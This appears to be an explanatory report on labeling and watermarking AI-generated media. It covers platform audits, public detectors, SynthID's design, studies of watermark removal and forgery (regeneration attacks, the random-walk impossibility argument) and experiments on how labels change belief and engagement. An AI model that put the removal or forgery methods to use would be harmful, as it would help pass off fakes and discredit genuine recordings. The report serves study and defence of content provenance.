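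Indicator also found that the device used to upload a post affected whether it got a label. A likely explanation is that some phones and apps convert or compress a file before sending it. The same video could then keep its metadata when uploaded from a computer but lose it when uploaded from a phone, even though the uploader had done nothing to hide its origin.

After Indicator's first audit, Meta, Pinterest and TikTok did not dispute the findings and said labeling was a work in progress. Google, LinkedIn and OpenAI did not reply. Meta now says on its policy page that it is "not possible to label every AI-generated image, video, or audio". The Oversight Board accepts that there are real obstacles, since some generators add no metadata and users can easily strip it.

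These obstacles could excuse a platform that misses a screen recording, but they do not explain why Google and Meta regularly failed to label content from their own AI tools in the first audit. Each company controlled both the generator and the platform, so it did not have to wait for anyone else to adopt a standard. Claire Leibowicz of the Partnership on AI, a nonprofit that develops guidelines with technology companies, asked companies to name the specific technical problems so that others could help solve them. Naming them would be more useful than saying only that labeling is difficult, because outsiders could then check which problems the companies had solved.

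### What audits and totals leave out

Indicator's audits used files from large companies that have promised to mark their output, and the auditor was not trying to deceive anyone. If a platform misses such a file, it will probably also miss one whose maker has removed the marks. The audits are less informative when a platform succeeds, because it may label every untouched OpenAI image and still miss one that a forger has edited.

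The number of posts is a smaller problem. Instagram labeled 15 of 105 images, and ordinary sampling error gives a range of about 9% to 22%, which is low at either end. But that range assumes a random sample of AI content on Instagram, and these images all came from three companies. Adding images from Midjourney or from a model run at home could change the result considerably.

The audits also cannot show how often platforms label genuine content by mistake, because Indicator posted only AI-generated material. A platform that put an AI label on every upload would have scored 100%. A fuller audit would include ordinary photographs, photographs with minor AI corrections and genuine recordings of public figures.

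Both audits are also partly out of date. They took place before YouTube began automatic labeling in May, before the EU and California required generators to add marks, and before Meta limited the reach of unlabeled posts.

Neither audit measured label coverage, which depends partly on how many ordinary uploaders declare their content. Coverage could be higher than the audit scores if a platform's users are honest, or much lower if many people post files without marks.

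The platforms' own totals do not fill this gap because, like China's official figures, they count only labeled items. TikTok's 3 billion labeled items would mean coverage of 75% if people had posted 4 billion AI-generated items, but only 10% if they had posted 30 billion. In the 29 days Meta reported on, users viewed more than 360 million labeled items on Facebook and more than 330 million on Instagram, but Meta did not estimate how many AI-generated items lacked a label. Human work mislabeled as AI-generated can also inflate platforms' totals.

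A platform could estimate what share of its AI-generated uploads are labeled by closely examining a random sample of all uploads, including their account histories and original files. The estimate would still miss some convincing fakes, but it would be much more informative than the total number of labeled uploads. Weighting the sample by views would improve it further, because one unlabeled video with a million viewers matters more than a thousand that nobody watches.

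### Detectors for the public

When a platform shows no label, a viewer can still try the detector offered by the company whose AI may have made the video. In August 2026 Indicator and WITNESS examined 13 companies with enough users to fall under California's law at the time. The 13 included Google, Meta, Microsoft, OpenAI, the avatar makers HeyGen and Synthesia, and the audio generators ElevenLabs and Suno. Indicator and WITNESS left out Anthropic because it does not generate photorealistic images or video.

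The census, which comprised 243 tests, found no dedicated public detector at seven of the 13 companies. Only one of the other six companies' detectors recognized all the test images from its own company's generator. This is a poor result, because the main purpose of such a tool is to recognize its own company's output. The census came shortly after California's requirement took effect but before the EU's December deadline for generators already on the market, so some of the missing tools may have appeared since.

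The detectors also differ in which files they accept. The EBU (2026), an association of public broadcasters, reviewed several of them after the summer. A reporter with the mayor's video could submit it to Google's detector through the Gemini chatbot if the file was no larger than 100 megabytes. Meta's detector, which *Meta is Signing the EU AI Act Code of Practice on Transparency* (Reinisch, 2026) calls a research demo, accepted videos of up to 50 megabytes. OpenAI's accepted only still images and audio, so journalists tried submitting screenshots of individual video frames, which at best give an indication about the whole clip.

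TikTok's preview tool covers content from several products of its parent company, ByteDance, including the video editor CapCut. Google and OpenAI both use SynthID watermarks, but each company's detector recognized only that company's content, so the reporter would still have to try both detectors.

The chipmaker Nvidia has a forensic detector for newsrooms and content moderators. It looks for statistical traces of AI generation in each frame of a video. The European Broadcasting Union had mixed results with the public demo.

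## How well marks survive editing and deliberate removal

Indicator's auditors did not try to hide where their test files came from. In ordinary use, people crop pictures, take screenshots and forward videos through apps that compress them, and some people remove marks on purpose. What defeats a mark depends on its type:

| Mark | Usually survives | Usually lost through |
|---|---|---|
| Visible label | Re-saving, compression, screenshots | Cropping, or cutting the labeled frames |
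| Metadata, signed or unsigned | Copying the unchanged file | Screenshots, screen recording, re-saving in software that drops it |
| Watermark | Compression, resizing, filters, most screenshots | Heavy cropping, some photos of screens, rebuilding the picture with another AI model |

Watermarks are the hardest marks to remove. Whether a visible notice or metadata survives better depends on the edit. A screen recording keeps a notice in the corner but loses the metadata, while cropping in a program that supports C2PA can remove the notice and keep the metadata.

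### How SynthID marks a picture

SynthID, Google DeepMind's watermark, uses two neural networks for images. The encoder changes the pixels of a finished picture by amounts too small to notice, and the detector scores how likely a picture is to contain the mark. Because the encoder works on finished pictures, it can mark the output of any generator. *SynthID-Image* describes how Google trains the networks together:

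1. The encoder marks a picture.
2. Software applies random edits, such as compression or rotation, to the marked picture and to an unmarked one.
3. The detector scores both, and training adjusts the networks to reduce missed marks and false alarms.
4. After training, engineers use a separate set of pictures to choose the score above which the detector reports a watermark.

The encoder f adds a mark to a picture x, the detector g checks pictures for the mark, and τ is a random edit. Training minimizes g's average error in classifying τ(f(x)) as marked and τ(x) as unmarked. The difference between x and f(x) must stay below a limit, ε.

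A larger ε allows a stronger mark that survives harsher edits, but people may see it. Storing more data in the mark makes it harder to hide or easier to damage. With a lower cutoff, the detector finds more damaged marks but wrongly flags more unmarked pictures. StegaStamp, an older watermark, withstands noise and compression extremely well, but human raters found more visible flaws in its pictures than in those of any other method Google tested. Plain logos and sparse drawings are especially hard to mark because they have little detail to hide a mark in.

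### Ordinary edits

Google tested the version of SynthID that it offers to partners on 10,000 photographs and 30 common edits. With the cutoff set for a false positive rate of 0.1%, the detector found 99.98% of the marks when the strength of the edits varied at random, and 99.72% at the harshest settings. The best of the seven alternatives found 91% and 83%, respectively. Two versions of TrustMark, Adobe's open watermark for recovering lost C2PA records, found about 66% and 79% at random strengths. But Google chose the edits and trains its watermark to withstand common ones, so the results are weaker evidence of how well the mark survives edits Google did not anticipate.

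Meta introduced a separate watermark, Content Seal, with its Muse Image generator in July 2026. The company claimed that the mark would survive cropping, compression, resizing and screenshots (Yildirim, 2026, *Meta's AI Detector Can't Detect Images It Generated Itself, Report Finds*). Reuters tested this days later on 40 Muse Image pictures. Meta's detector recognized all 40 originals but missed 55% of them after reporters cropped them to between a third and a half of their size (Vyas and Davis, 2026, *Meta AI image detector fails to identify some of its own cropped AI images*). Meta replied that the tool was a preview and that heavy cropping could destroy the signal.

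With only 40 pictures, the true miss rate for such crops could be from about 40% to 69%. Even the lower figure is a problem, because people often crop pictures before sharing them. However, *Watermarking across Modalities for Content Tracing and Generative AI* (2025) describes a research method that still detected the watermark in 90% of images cropped to a tenth of their original size, with one false positive per million.

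Photographing a screen damages a watermark more than taking a screenshot does, because the camera adds glare, distortion and its own processing. The EBU saw SynthID fail to recognize a photo of a screen showing a Google-made image. In July 2026, a fake picture of the US senator Mitch McConnell in a hospital bed spread online, partly through screenshots, but the fact-checking site Snopes still found a SynthID watermark in it, according to The Next Web's *Google’s SynthID watermark just debunked its first high-profile deepfake*.

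Sometimes the checking tool fails even though the watermark is intact. In January, Google's Gemini chatbot gave The Intercept (2026) contradictory answers about whether an image posted by the White House carried a SynthID mark. In *Warning*, an article for the fact-checking site Lead Stories, Schenk (2026) described similar contradictions about a single video file. A chatbot can misstate a detector's result when putting it into words. On 7 October, Google released a standalone detector, which should avoid this problem.

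Researchers have published less about audio and video than about images. *Who Gets Flagged?* (Nemecek, Zafar and colleagues, 2026) reviewed seven standard test suites for watermarks and found only one, for audio, that compared results across languages or groups of people. In that suite, which covered 25 languages, detectors wrongly found a watermark in women's speech more often than in men's after some alterations. Genuine recordings of women could therefore be more likely to be falsely labeled as AI-generated, though no one has published such a comparison for the products companies now use.

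### Deliberate removal

Most successful attacks on watermarks rebuild the picture with another AI model. *What Limits Robustness in Deep Image Watermarking* (2026) explains that this produces a new picture with the same content rather than a damaged copy of the old one. A watermark that passes every compression and blurring test can therefore still be lost when a model rebuilds the picture.

Cao, Li and colleagues (2026) tested a removal method on nine image watermarks and two video watermarks from the research literature. They assumed an attacker who does not know which watermark a picture contains and cannot use its detector. Most of the watermarks carry hidden data, so the main measure was the share of bits that a detector read correctly, where guessing would give 50%.

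| Watermarks tested | Unedited | After ordinary edits | After removal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Eight image watermarks with hidden data (bits read correctly) | 99.8% | 90–95% | 53% |
| One image watermark without data (pictures detected) | 100% | 91–98% | 43% |
| Two video watermarks (bits read correctly) | 100% | Not tested | 47% and 50% |

The 53% average somewhat overstates how completely the marks were removed. Three of the eight scores were below 50% and offset higher ones, including one of 65%. If a mark held 100 bits, guessing would get 65 or more right less than 0.2% of the time, so a detector that only checked whether a mark was present might still find it.

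The researchers also tried nine removal methods, including older ones, on 20 pictures with Google's SynthID watermark. Eight of the methods defeated detection in all 20 pictures. The ninth, a weak form of rebuilding that Google had trained SynthID to resist, failed every time. The researchers checked the pictures through Gemini, and the chatbot's unreliability could have inflated the success rates. But Gemini detected the mark in all 20 pictures after the failed attack, so this probably does not explain the result. With only 20 pictures, a method that succeeded every time could still have a true success rate of about 83%.

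Older methods often damaged the picture. The eight successful methods got between 1.21 (worst) and 3.87 (best) on a combined quality score. These scores come from automated measures, which Google's researchers consider unreliable substitutes for human judgment. A picture can look fine to a casual viewer but have changes in a face or a badge that would expose a forger.

The evidence on video is weaker. The test clips had 16 small frames each, far fewer than the roughly 900 in the mayor's 30-second video. A faster version of the method took half a second per image on a data-center chip, so it would process 900 frames in under eight minutes, but it left 76% of the bits readable in one of the two video watermarks.

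Defenders are improving too. *SERUM* (2026) presents a watermark whose detector still found over 99% of marked pictures after several removal attacks, at a false positive rate of 1%. After the most destructive attack, it found 58%. But *Towards Robust Content Watermarking Against Removal and Forgery Attacks* (2026) compared several designs and found that one of the best at surviving ordinary edits was vulnerable to deliberate attacks, while another that resisted forgery survived ordinary edits poorly.

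Companies can update a detector when a new attack appears, but they cannot strengthen the marks in files that people have already downloaded.

### Why no watermark is permanent

Zhang, Edelman and colleagues (2023), in *Watermarks in the Sand*, proved that under certain assumptions a "strong" watermark is impossible. They call a watermark strong if an attacker with limited computing power cannot remove it without making the output significantly worse. A "weak" watermark withstands only a specified set of changes. The proof makes two assumptions about the attacker:

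- The attacker can judge quality, meaning whether a changed output is still as good a response to the original prompt.
- The attacker can make small random changes that preserve quality reasonably often, and a long series of such changes can lead from one good output to any other.

An attacker can try to remove a watermark by changing a small part of the picture, keeping the change if the picture is still good, and repeating this many times. After enough steps of this random walk, the picture hardly depends on the original. A detector with a low false positive rate can flag only a small share of the good pictures that fit the prompt, because otherwise it would often flag unmarked ones. The chance that it still flags the attacker's picture is therefore close to the false positive rate. If that rate is 0.1%, the attack would succeed about 99.9% of the time, even if the attacker did not know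 the secret key or which watermark the company used.

The final picture need not show the same scene. A forger who wants a convincing confession may not care if the mayor's tie or the curtains change in the process. Someone who needs to preserve one exact picture can accept fewer changes, so the second assumption is less likely to hold.

Zhang and colleagues used the approach to remove three text watermarks and two image watermarks with only minor loss of quality. One objection is that judging quality automatically was difficult for images and video in 2023. They expected this to get easier as models improved, because a model that can produce good pictures can usually also judge them.

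The theorem does not establish how much time or money removal takes. The number of steps depends on how quickly the starting point stops affecting where the walk ends up, which is hard to calculate for real images. An attack can count as efficient in theory and still be too slow or expensive for most people. Zhang and colleagues accept that weak watermarks can make misinformation more expensive to produce. Laws that require permanent marks need a qualification such as California's "technically feasible", because the requirement may be impossible to meet if taken literally.

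### Forged marks

Forgery puts a valid AI watermark on content that the AI system did not make. Researchers have studied it less than removal. In *Transferable Black-Box One-Shot Forging of Watermarks via Image Preference Models*, Souček, Rebuffi and colleagues (2025) present a forgery method that needs only one watermarked image and no knowledge of the watermarking system. Most of them work at Meta, which has its own watermark.

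A forged watermark may do more harm than a removed one. A missing watermark never proved that a picture was genuine, so removing one only takes away a clue. Forging one makes the AI company's own detector give a wrong answer that people have reason to trust. If a mayor's allies put an AI watermark on a reporter's genuine recording of a bribe, anyone who checked it would find apparent proof that it was fake. *Reject and Report* (2026) adds that once forgery is possible, even a real watermark no longer proves where an image came from. Someone caught with a deepfake could claim that an enemy had added the mark.

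Removing marks is probably more common than forging them, since anyone who wants a fake to pass as real has a reason to try it. A reporter can also rebut a forged mark with the original file or a signed camera record, if one exists.

A small AI edit can make a real photo look AI-made, as Meta's early labels showed, and an attacker could make such an edit on purpose, according to The Decoder, a technology news site. Discrediting a real photo may therefore not require forgery. A SynthID check would not settle whether the photo was real, because Google told the fact-checking charity Full Fact that the mark cannot show whether AI made a whole image or only edited it, according to Full Fact's *A fact checker's guide to spotting if something is AI*.

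In October 2026, Full Fact (2026) found that Google's detector had flagged five images shared by politicians as made or edited with AI, although the people who posted them denied this. Google then updated the detector. Some of the posters may not have known that their phone or editing program used AI, but a politician accused of posting a fake would still have had to explain the result.

Google lists two defenses against forged watermarks. It ties each watermark to the picture's content, so a mark copied to another picture should not work. A company can also accept a watermark only if the picture matches a stored fingerprint of something it generated. Checks for forgery also make mistakes. One tested in *Reject and Report* caught only 20% to 24% of one kind of forgery but raised an alert for 97% to 98% of blurred images with genuine watermarks.

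### Generators that leave the mark out

A forger doesn't need to remove a mark if they use a generator that adds none. Anyone can download an open-weight model, one whose developer has published its internal parameters, and run it on their own computer. If the watermark is added in a separate step after generation, as with SynthID, the user can skip that step.

Developers can instead train the model so that its output contains the watermark. The method that survived cropping to a tenth of the image works this way. People who use the model unmodified will then produce watermarked images, but someone who controls the parameters can retrain the model to remove the watermark, and outsiders can still attack the images. When Cao and colleagues attacked this watermark, the detector read 49% of the bits correctly, no better than guessing.

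California's coming ban on hosting models that do not mark their output will not remove copies that people already have. Making a watermark such as SynthID much harder to remove would therefore have a limited effect, because a determined forger could switch to an unmarked model if its videos were convincing enough.

### Is catching ordinary users enough?

Defenders of marking reply that it does not have to stop everyone. Sarah Barrington, a researcher at the University of California, Berkeley, told Reuters that catching 90% of cases would still be "a great leap from 0". Google says perfect security is impossible and aims to make attacks difficult and expensive. The McConnell picture supports this view, because it spread widely and its maker had left the watermark in.

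The argument is sound for people who share AI pictures without wanting to deceive anyone, and for careless hoaxers. It is weaker if the 10% of fakes that lose their marks cause most of the harm. For example, if 900 of 1,000 fake political videos keep their marks, but each of the other 100 gets 20 times as many views as a marked one, detectors would catch 90% of the videos. Those videos would account for only 31% of the views.

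The effort needed to remove a mark also depends on who is removing it. Developing a removal method takes expertise, but it has to be done only once. If someone turns the method into a simple app, later users need only a few minutes. The EBU reports that people have already made tools they say remove SynthID, though their word is not evidence that the tools work. Legal bans like China's add some risk for people who offer or use such tools.

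Removal studies cannot settle this dispute, because they measure what skilled researchers can do rather than what people actually do. Success stories are also a biased sample. The McConnell case, for example, made news because the mark was there. A better test would start with fakes that fact-checkers had exposed by other means, such as finding the original footage. Researchers could then measure what share still carried a mark, weight the result by views, and repeat this every few months. If the share fell, they would need to find out whether people were removing marks or switching to unmarked generators. The defense would be strong if most widely seen fakes kept their marks even after removal tools became easy to find.

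### One watermark for several companies

OpenAI adopted the SynthID watermark in 2026, and *Google is signing the EU AI Act Code of Practice* (Massin, 2026) also lists Apple, ElevenLabs, Kakao and Nvidia as partners. The watermark is spreading beyond the EU code's signatories, since Apple and ElevenLabs had not signed the code's provider section by mid-November. Meta still uses Content Seal instead.

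Google's October detector covers its partners' AI tools as well as its own, according to Kohli (2026), in *We're making it easier to identify AI-generated content globally*. Romero (2026), in *Google's SynthID AI content detector expands globally*, reports that the detector checks images and videos and will cover Apple's models "soon". A reporter with the mayor's video can therefore rule out several companies' marks with one query, though a negative result would not rule out Meta's generator or an open-weight model. Smaller companies can also use the shared watermark, which has already been tested, instead of developing their own.

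A successful attack on a shared watermark could affect every company that uses it. Google's researchers warn that customers who run the encoder can compare pictures before and after marking, which makes attacks easier. Releasing several similar versions can also help attackers use what they learn from one against another. The hidden data can identify which customer marked a picture, but an attacker could forge it so that the picture is attributed to the wrong company.

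Forgers can also use free public detectors to check whether they have removed a mark. Google suggests limiting the number of queries, but the EU code rules out such limits for researchers and journalists, so companies may have to rely on verified accounts for heavy users.

A shared detector also makes competitors and newsrooms dependent on the company that runs it. Google can improve results for every partner at once by fixing an error in its detector, but a faulty update could mislabel their users' pictures just as widely.

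## How labels change what people believe and trust

A label may not change what viewers think, even if it survives editing and appears on the screen. Most evidence on this comes from survey experiments, in which researchers randomly assign people to see the same post with different labels or no label, then ask what they believe.

Researchers often report a label's effect in standard deviations (SD), which measure how widely people's answers vary. If a label lowers belief by 0.2 SD, the average person who sees it is about as convinced as someone at the 42nd percentile of the group without a label, instead of the 50th.

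### Noticing the label and understanding its wording

Wittenberg, Epstein and colleagues (2025), in *Labeling AI-generated media online*, ran two experiments with a total of 7,579 Americans. Each person saw one social media post with an AI-generated image that journalists or fact-checkers had identified as misleading. Some saw a label in a small banner below the image, and a control group saw no label. After an unrelated task, participants rated how much they believed the post's main claims.

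| Label | Date and participants | Change in belief |
|---|---|---|
| "AI-generated" | October 2023; 3,223 | −0.14 SD |
| "False" | Same | −0.23 SD |
| "Manipulated" | Same | −0.27 SD |
| Altered and could mislead | December 2023; 4,356 | −0.28 SD |
| AI-generated and could mislead | Same | −0.34 SD |

All the labels lowered belief, but "manipulated" lowered it about twice as much as "AI-generated". The AI label better explained how the image was made. On its own, the AI label had no measurable effect on people's stated willingness to share, like or comment on the post.

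Two differently worded labels had nearly the same effect in a German experiment. Pawelczyk, Dimmery and Yan (2026), in *Implied Authenticity Effect?*, showed 877 Instagram users 12 posts each in April 2025. Half the posts had AI-made or AI-altered images and half had real news photographs. The label "AI-generated" lowered the perceived authenticity of the labeled images by 0.27 SD, and "Misleading" lowered it by 0.28 SD. The researchers suggest that people treat any label as a general warning to be cautious. But the text under "Misleading" also stated that AI had generated the media, so both labels disclosed the use of AI.

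People can also miss a label. Some of Wittenberg's participants wrote that they had not spotted the banner at first, although they were shown only one post. The Dais' *Human or AI* describes a Canadian experiment with a mock version of Facebook. Small labels had no meaningful effect on trust or sharing, and labels that filled the screen worked best. This matters for the EU icons because the code of practice sets no minimum size for them.

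People who notice a label may not understand it. *Drowning in AI Slop* (2026), a study of platforms' labeling practices, cites research in which users said they valued AI labels and other research in which users were confused about what the labels meant. In *The paradox of AI content labeling*, Gong, Peng and colleagues (2026) tested clear labels, ambiguous labels and no label on 760 people in simulated versions of Bilibili and TikTok. They found that ambiguous labels acted as a barrier between users and the content. On a Chinese platform, viewers of the mayor's video may read only that it is "suspected" to be AI-generated. That wording reflects the platform's uncertainty, but viewers still have to decide how to respond to it.

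### True content loses credibility too

Wittenberg and colleagues tested only misleading posts, so they could not tell whether labels help people distinguish true from false. *People are skeptical of headlines labeled as AI-generated* (Altay and Gilardi, 2024) tested both true and false headlines. In its first experiment, in 2023, almost 2,000 Americans saw 16 headlines, half of them true. ChatGPT had written half and people had written the rest.

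The label "Generated by Artificial Intelligence" lowered the perceived accuracy of AI-written headlines by 0.21 points on a six-point scale. Without labels, participants rated true headlines 1.32 points higher than false ones. The label lowered both ratings by similar amounts, so participants became more skeptical but no better at telling true headlines from false ones.

People also gave lower ratings to human-written headlines that wrongly carried the AI label. Combined ratings for accuracy and willingness to share fell by 0.12 to 0.20 points, depending on the comparison group. A "false" label on false headlines lowered these ratings by 0.56 points, and its overall effect was more than three times that of the AI label. However, someone has to check the facts before applying a "false" label, while software can apply an AI label as soon as it finds a hidden mark.

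A second experiment in March 2024, with about 3,000 people in the United States and the United Kingdom, examined why the AI label has this effect. Some participants received a definition of "AI-generated" before they saw the headlines:

- If the definition was that AI had chosen the topic and written the whole article, the label lowered ratings about as much as it did with no definition.
- If AI had written a first draft from a journalist's sources, the label had no significant effect.
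- If a journalist had written the article and AI had only improved its style, the label also had no significant effect.

People apparently assume the most extensive use of AI unless told otherwise. A newspaper that used AI to shorten an article would therefore do better to say so than to label the article just "AI-generated".

*The Unintended Consequences of Labeling AI-Generated Media Online* points out that a label may lead people to confuse the authenticity of a picture with the truth of the information beside it. For example, if a mayor's office illustrates a real flood warning with an AI-made picture of a flooded street, a correct label on the picture may make some residents doubt the warning.

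In a study of more than 400 participants in the *Journal of Science Communication*, disclosing that AI had produced science posts made false posts more credible and correct ones less credible, according to The Debrief, a science and technology news site. The lower credibility of correct posts fits Altay and Gilardi's results, but the higher credibility of false posts contradicts both their study and Wittenberg's. Both of those studies had far larger samples, so the result for false posts needs replication before regulators rely on it.

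These effects may change as people get used to AI. *AI labeling reduces the perceived accuracy of online content* (2025) also found that labels made text seem less accurate, but the effect was smaller among people the researchers had first made more aware of AI-written text.

### Arguments persuade with or without a label

A label can make a text seem less accurate without making it less persuasive. Gallegos, Shani and colleagues (2025), in *Labeling Messages as AI-Generated Does Not Reduce Their Persuasive Effects*, studied 1,601 Americans in July 2024. Each read a message that GPT-4o had written in favor of one of four policies, such as letting colleges pay student athletes. The researchers told one group that an expert AI model had written the message, told another that a human policy expert had, and told a third nothing about the author.

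The messages raised support for the policies by an average of 9.74 points on a 100-point scale. The AI label changed this increase by 0.11 points compared with no label, with a 95% confidence interval from −1.73 to +1.96. The result is therefore consistent with a small loss of persuasive power, up to about 18% of the average effect, but not with a large one. Nearly everyone shown the AI label believed it, so disbelief does not explain the result.

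Three features of the experiment may have favored this result. The label called the AI an "expert", which ordinary labels do not. The messages relied on evidence and logic, which readers can assess without knowing the author. The researchers corrected factual errors, so they did not test whether a label protects people from false claims. But they chose topics on which few people had firm views, which should have made any effect of the label easier to detect.

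*AI labeling reduces the perceived accuracy of online content* reports similar results. The label reduced readers' interest in a policy but had no significant effect on their support for it. Whether the text was balanced or argued for one side made no significant difference.

Altay and Gilardi found that labels affected perceived accuracy, but Gallegos and colleagues found no significant effect. One possible reason is that a headline gives readers little to judge except its source, whereas a full argument also gives them reasons to weigh. If so, a label would cast more doubt on a bare claim that the mayor took a bribe than on an AI-written essay arguing that the town should replace him.

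### A bribery confession that viewers know is fake

*The continued influence of AI-generated deepfake videos despite transparency warnings* (Clark and Lewandowsky, 2026) tested a video very similar to the mayor's. In the 60-second clip, John Carter, a fictional local official, appears to be secretly filmed in a bar as he admits to taking a bribe. The researchers made a real version with an actor and a deepfake with another man's face. In a control version, slot machine noise covered the incriminating words.

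In their second experiment, 275 Americans watched one version. Before it, some saw a general warning that deepfakes exist, and others saw a specific warning that this video "has been identified and flagged as a deepfake". The table gives the share of each group who considered Carter guilty and cited the video as a reason:

| Video | No warning | General warning | Specific warning |
|---|---|---|---|
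| Deepfake | 86.5% | 62.5% | 47.1% |
| Real recording | 89.7% | 82.1% | 65.8% |
| Control | 10.4% | Not tested | Not tested |

The specific warning removed about half of the deepfake's effect, measured against the control group. Only 34 people saw the deepfake with that warning, so the true figure for such viewers could be from about 30% to 65%. But the other experiments gave similar results. In the first, with 175 people, 53.3% of those who received the specific warning still relied on the video to find Carter guilty. In the third, with 223 people in the United Kingdom, the deepfake showed a vegan influencer confessing to eating meat, and the warning reduced the share who relied on the video from 87.5% to 56.0%.

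Some participants may have distrusted the warning, so the researchers looked separately at those who accepted that the video was fake. About half of them still relied on the video (54% in the first experiment, 45% in the second and 50% in the third). In the first experiment, people who had seen the deepfake with a warning also considered Carter less suitable for public office than the control group did.

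The main objection is that Carter is fictional. Some participants may have called Carter guilty as filmgoers might call a character guilty, knowing that the story is invented. Clark and Lewandowsky saw no sign of this in the written explanations but could not rule it out. The objection weakens the estimate that half of viewers would keep believing a known fake about a real mayor. It weakens the finding that a warning helps less, because people with and without the warning judged the same fictional story.

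Spearing, Norgard and colleagues (2026), in *Credibility attacks do not enhance the impact of deepfake warnings*, replicated the partial effect in two experiments with 1,250 people each in the United Kingdom. Their deepfake showed a supposed witness accusing a local politician of a hit-and-run. A specific warning made people less likely to consider the politician guilty, but they remained more suspicious of him than people who had not seen the video. In the second experiment, a voiceover either praised the witness or described the witness as a publicity seeker with fraud convictions. With the warning and the critical voiceover, the video still had about half the effect it had with no warning and the favorable voiceover.

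The researchers draw on earlier work on corrections to explain this. A warning takes away the viewer's account of who caused the crash without supplying another, and people may keep using an account they doubt to avoid a gap in the story. This suggests that the mayor should not only point to the label but also show, if he can, where he really was that evening, so that viewers have a true account to replace the fake one.

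Spearing's study also used a fictional politician, and Clark and Lewandowsky worked on both studies, so the replication is not fully independent. *Deepfake videos degrade political reputations even when viewers realize they are fake* (Petrova, 2026) reports a similar result from another study. Deepfakes reduced support for the targeted politicians even when viewers suspected a fake, and fact-checks did not fully repair the damage.

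In Clark and Lewandowsky's second experiment, general warnings made people less willing to find Carter guilty, even when the recording was real, though they did not make people more likely to think the video was a deepfake. The researchers advise against such warnings because they may make people distrust all video. A specific warning on the real recording did more harm, cutting the share of people who relied on it from 90% to 66%. A false AI label on a reporter's genuine footage could therefore considerably help a guilty mayor.

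### Does a missing label suggest that content is real?

The implied authenticity effect is the tendency to trust unlabeled content more because other content has a label. The idea comes from research on fact-checking, in which Pennycook and colleagues found in 2020 that warnings on some false headlines made false headlines without warnings seem more accurate. They called this the implied truth effect. Readers who see warnings on some headlines may conclude that the others were checked and found to be true.

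Pawelczyk and colleagues convert the results of Pennycook's first experiment to a scale from 0 to 1. The warnings lowered belief in the headlines that carried them by 0.032 and raised belief in the others by 0.011, about a third as much.

In their own experiment, Pawelczyk and colleagues labeled three of the six AI images shown to each person in the labeled groups. Unlabeled images then seemed 0.019 more authentic on the same scale (0.057 SD), about a fifth the size of the labels' direct effect. The 95% confidence interval runs from 0.014 to 0.100 SD, so the effect is probably real but small.

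Whether the increase is harmful depends on which images it applies to. An increase only for real photographs would be welcome, because it would help people trust genuine images. The increase was statistically significant for real photographs (0.024) but not for unlabeled AI images (0.011). However, the study was too small to establish that the two increases differed.

Altay and Gilardi looked for the same effect in both of their experiments and found no significant change in ratings of unlabeled headlines. Their second estimate was an increase of 0.04 points on a six-point scale, with a confidence interval from −0.04 to 0.11. Pawelczyk's 0.019 would be about 0.095 points on that scale, which is inside the interval. The null result therefore does not contradict the German one, although the effect may also differ between headlines and images. *Drowning in AI Slop* cites a 2026 study by Feng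 and colleagues that found a harmful version of the effect, in which labels can increase belief in unlabeled AI content that is misleading.

Even a small increase in the perceived authenticity of unlabeled images could matter where few AI images are labeled. Suppose people see 100 AI images, and a label makes an image seem 0.09 less authentic, as in the German experiment, while each unlabeled image seems 0.019 more authentic. If the platform labels 33, the images seem less authentic on average than they would with no labels. If it labels only 10, the 90 small gains outweigh the 10 larger losses, and the images seem slightly more authentic on average. The break-even point is about 17%. Instagram labeled 14% of the images in Indicator's March audit. The calculation probably overstates the danger, because people who see very few labels may not draw any conclusion from a missing one.

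### The cost of honest disclosure

Labels can also change how people treat whoever discloses the use of AI. Altay and Gilardi cite an experiment by Toff and Simon in which an AI label reduced the perceived trustworthiness of news articles by 3.63 percentage points. Listing the sources the AI had used greatly reduced this effect. The loss of trust seems limited to the labeled item, since neither of Altay and Gilardi's experiments found that AI labels lowered trust in the news in general.

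Creators who disclose AI use on social media can lose likes as well as trust. *Made with AI* (Carney, Riveros and Tully, 2024) compared audience responses to TikTok posts before and after the platform began requiring disclosure, and also ran online experiments. The analysis covered about a million posts, and those that people knew to be AI-made received 7% to 8% fewer likes, according to Science Says' summary, *"Made with AI" gets lower engagement*. Evidence from a real platform is valuable, but a before-and-after comparison can also reflect other changes, such as a shift in what creators posted.

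How much an AI label reduces engagement seems to depend on the kind of post. *AI Content Labeling and User Engagement on Social Media* describes two experiments using Instagram profiles, one with 325 people and the other with 371. Copenhagen Business School's *AI labels reduce social media engagement* reports that the label reduced engagement much more for emotional posts, such as a travel influencer's sunset, than for factual ones.

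*The Impact of Realism and AI Disclosure on Virtual Influencer Effectiveness* reports a field experiment with more than 1.8 million consumers. When advertisements disclosed that an influencer was AI-made, fewer people clicked the link or watched the video for three seconds. The experiment is stronger evidence about behavior than a survey, but it concerns advertising rather than news or politics.

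Wittenberg and colleagues found no such loss from the "AI-generated" label, but they measured only what people said they would do.

Creators who expect an AI label to lose them viewers have a reason to hide their use of AI. *When Is Self-Disclosure Optimal?* (Wu, Zhang and Mehra, 2026) models this choice by comparing a system in which only the platform looks for AI content with one in which creators must disclose it or risk a penalty. Suppose, for example, that an honest label reduces a post's likes by 7.5% and getting caught without one reduces them by half. Hiding the use of AI would then preserve more likes on average whenever the chance of getting caught is below 15%. A platform can make hiding less attractive by detecting more AI content, raising the penalty or reducing what creators lose by disclosing.

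YouTube and Instagram promise not to reduce the reach of labeled posts, but their recommendation systems may still do so if viewers like those posts less. Labeling also penalizes the wrong people, because an honest artist loses likes while the person behind the mayor's fake confession never intended to disclose anything. Publishers have a similar reason to rely on the EU's editorial exception instead of labeling AI-written articles.

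### From a survey to a social media feed

Survey experiments probably overstate the effect of a small label in everyday use, because they make people look at it. Wittenberg's participants saw a single post, and Spearing's warning stayed on the screen by itself for at least five seconds before the video began. On a phone, a viewer may scroll past the mayor's video and its label in less time than that.

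Researchers also exclude people who do not pay attention. Wittenberg's first experiment left out 770 of the 4,166 people who agreed to take part because they failed one of two simple attention checks. Clark and Lewandowsky excluded anyone who could not recall a detail from the end of the video. These are sensible ways to get clean data, but the results may not apply to inattentive people, who also use social media.

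If an "AI-generated" label lowers belief by 0.14 SD when people look at a post carefully, but only one in five people notices the label in a feed, the average effect in the feed would be about 0.03 SD. If the platform labels only a third of AI-generated posts, the average effect across all of them would be about 0.01 SD. The one-in-five figure is an assumption, because Meta's count of taps on its label doesn't show how many people read it.

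Labels may weaken further over time. Most of these experiments measured beliefs within minutes, so they do not show whether the effect lasts until an election. Wittenberg and colleagues note that warnings can lose force with repetition, and a heavy user may now see many AI labels a day. Familiarity could also help, since people who know what a label means may recognize it faster.

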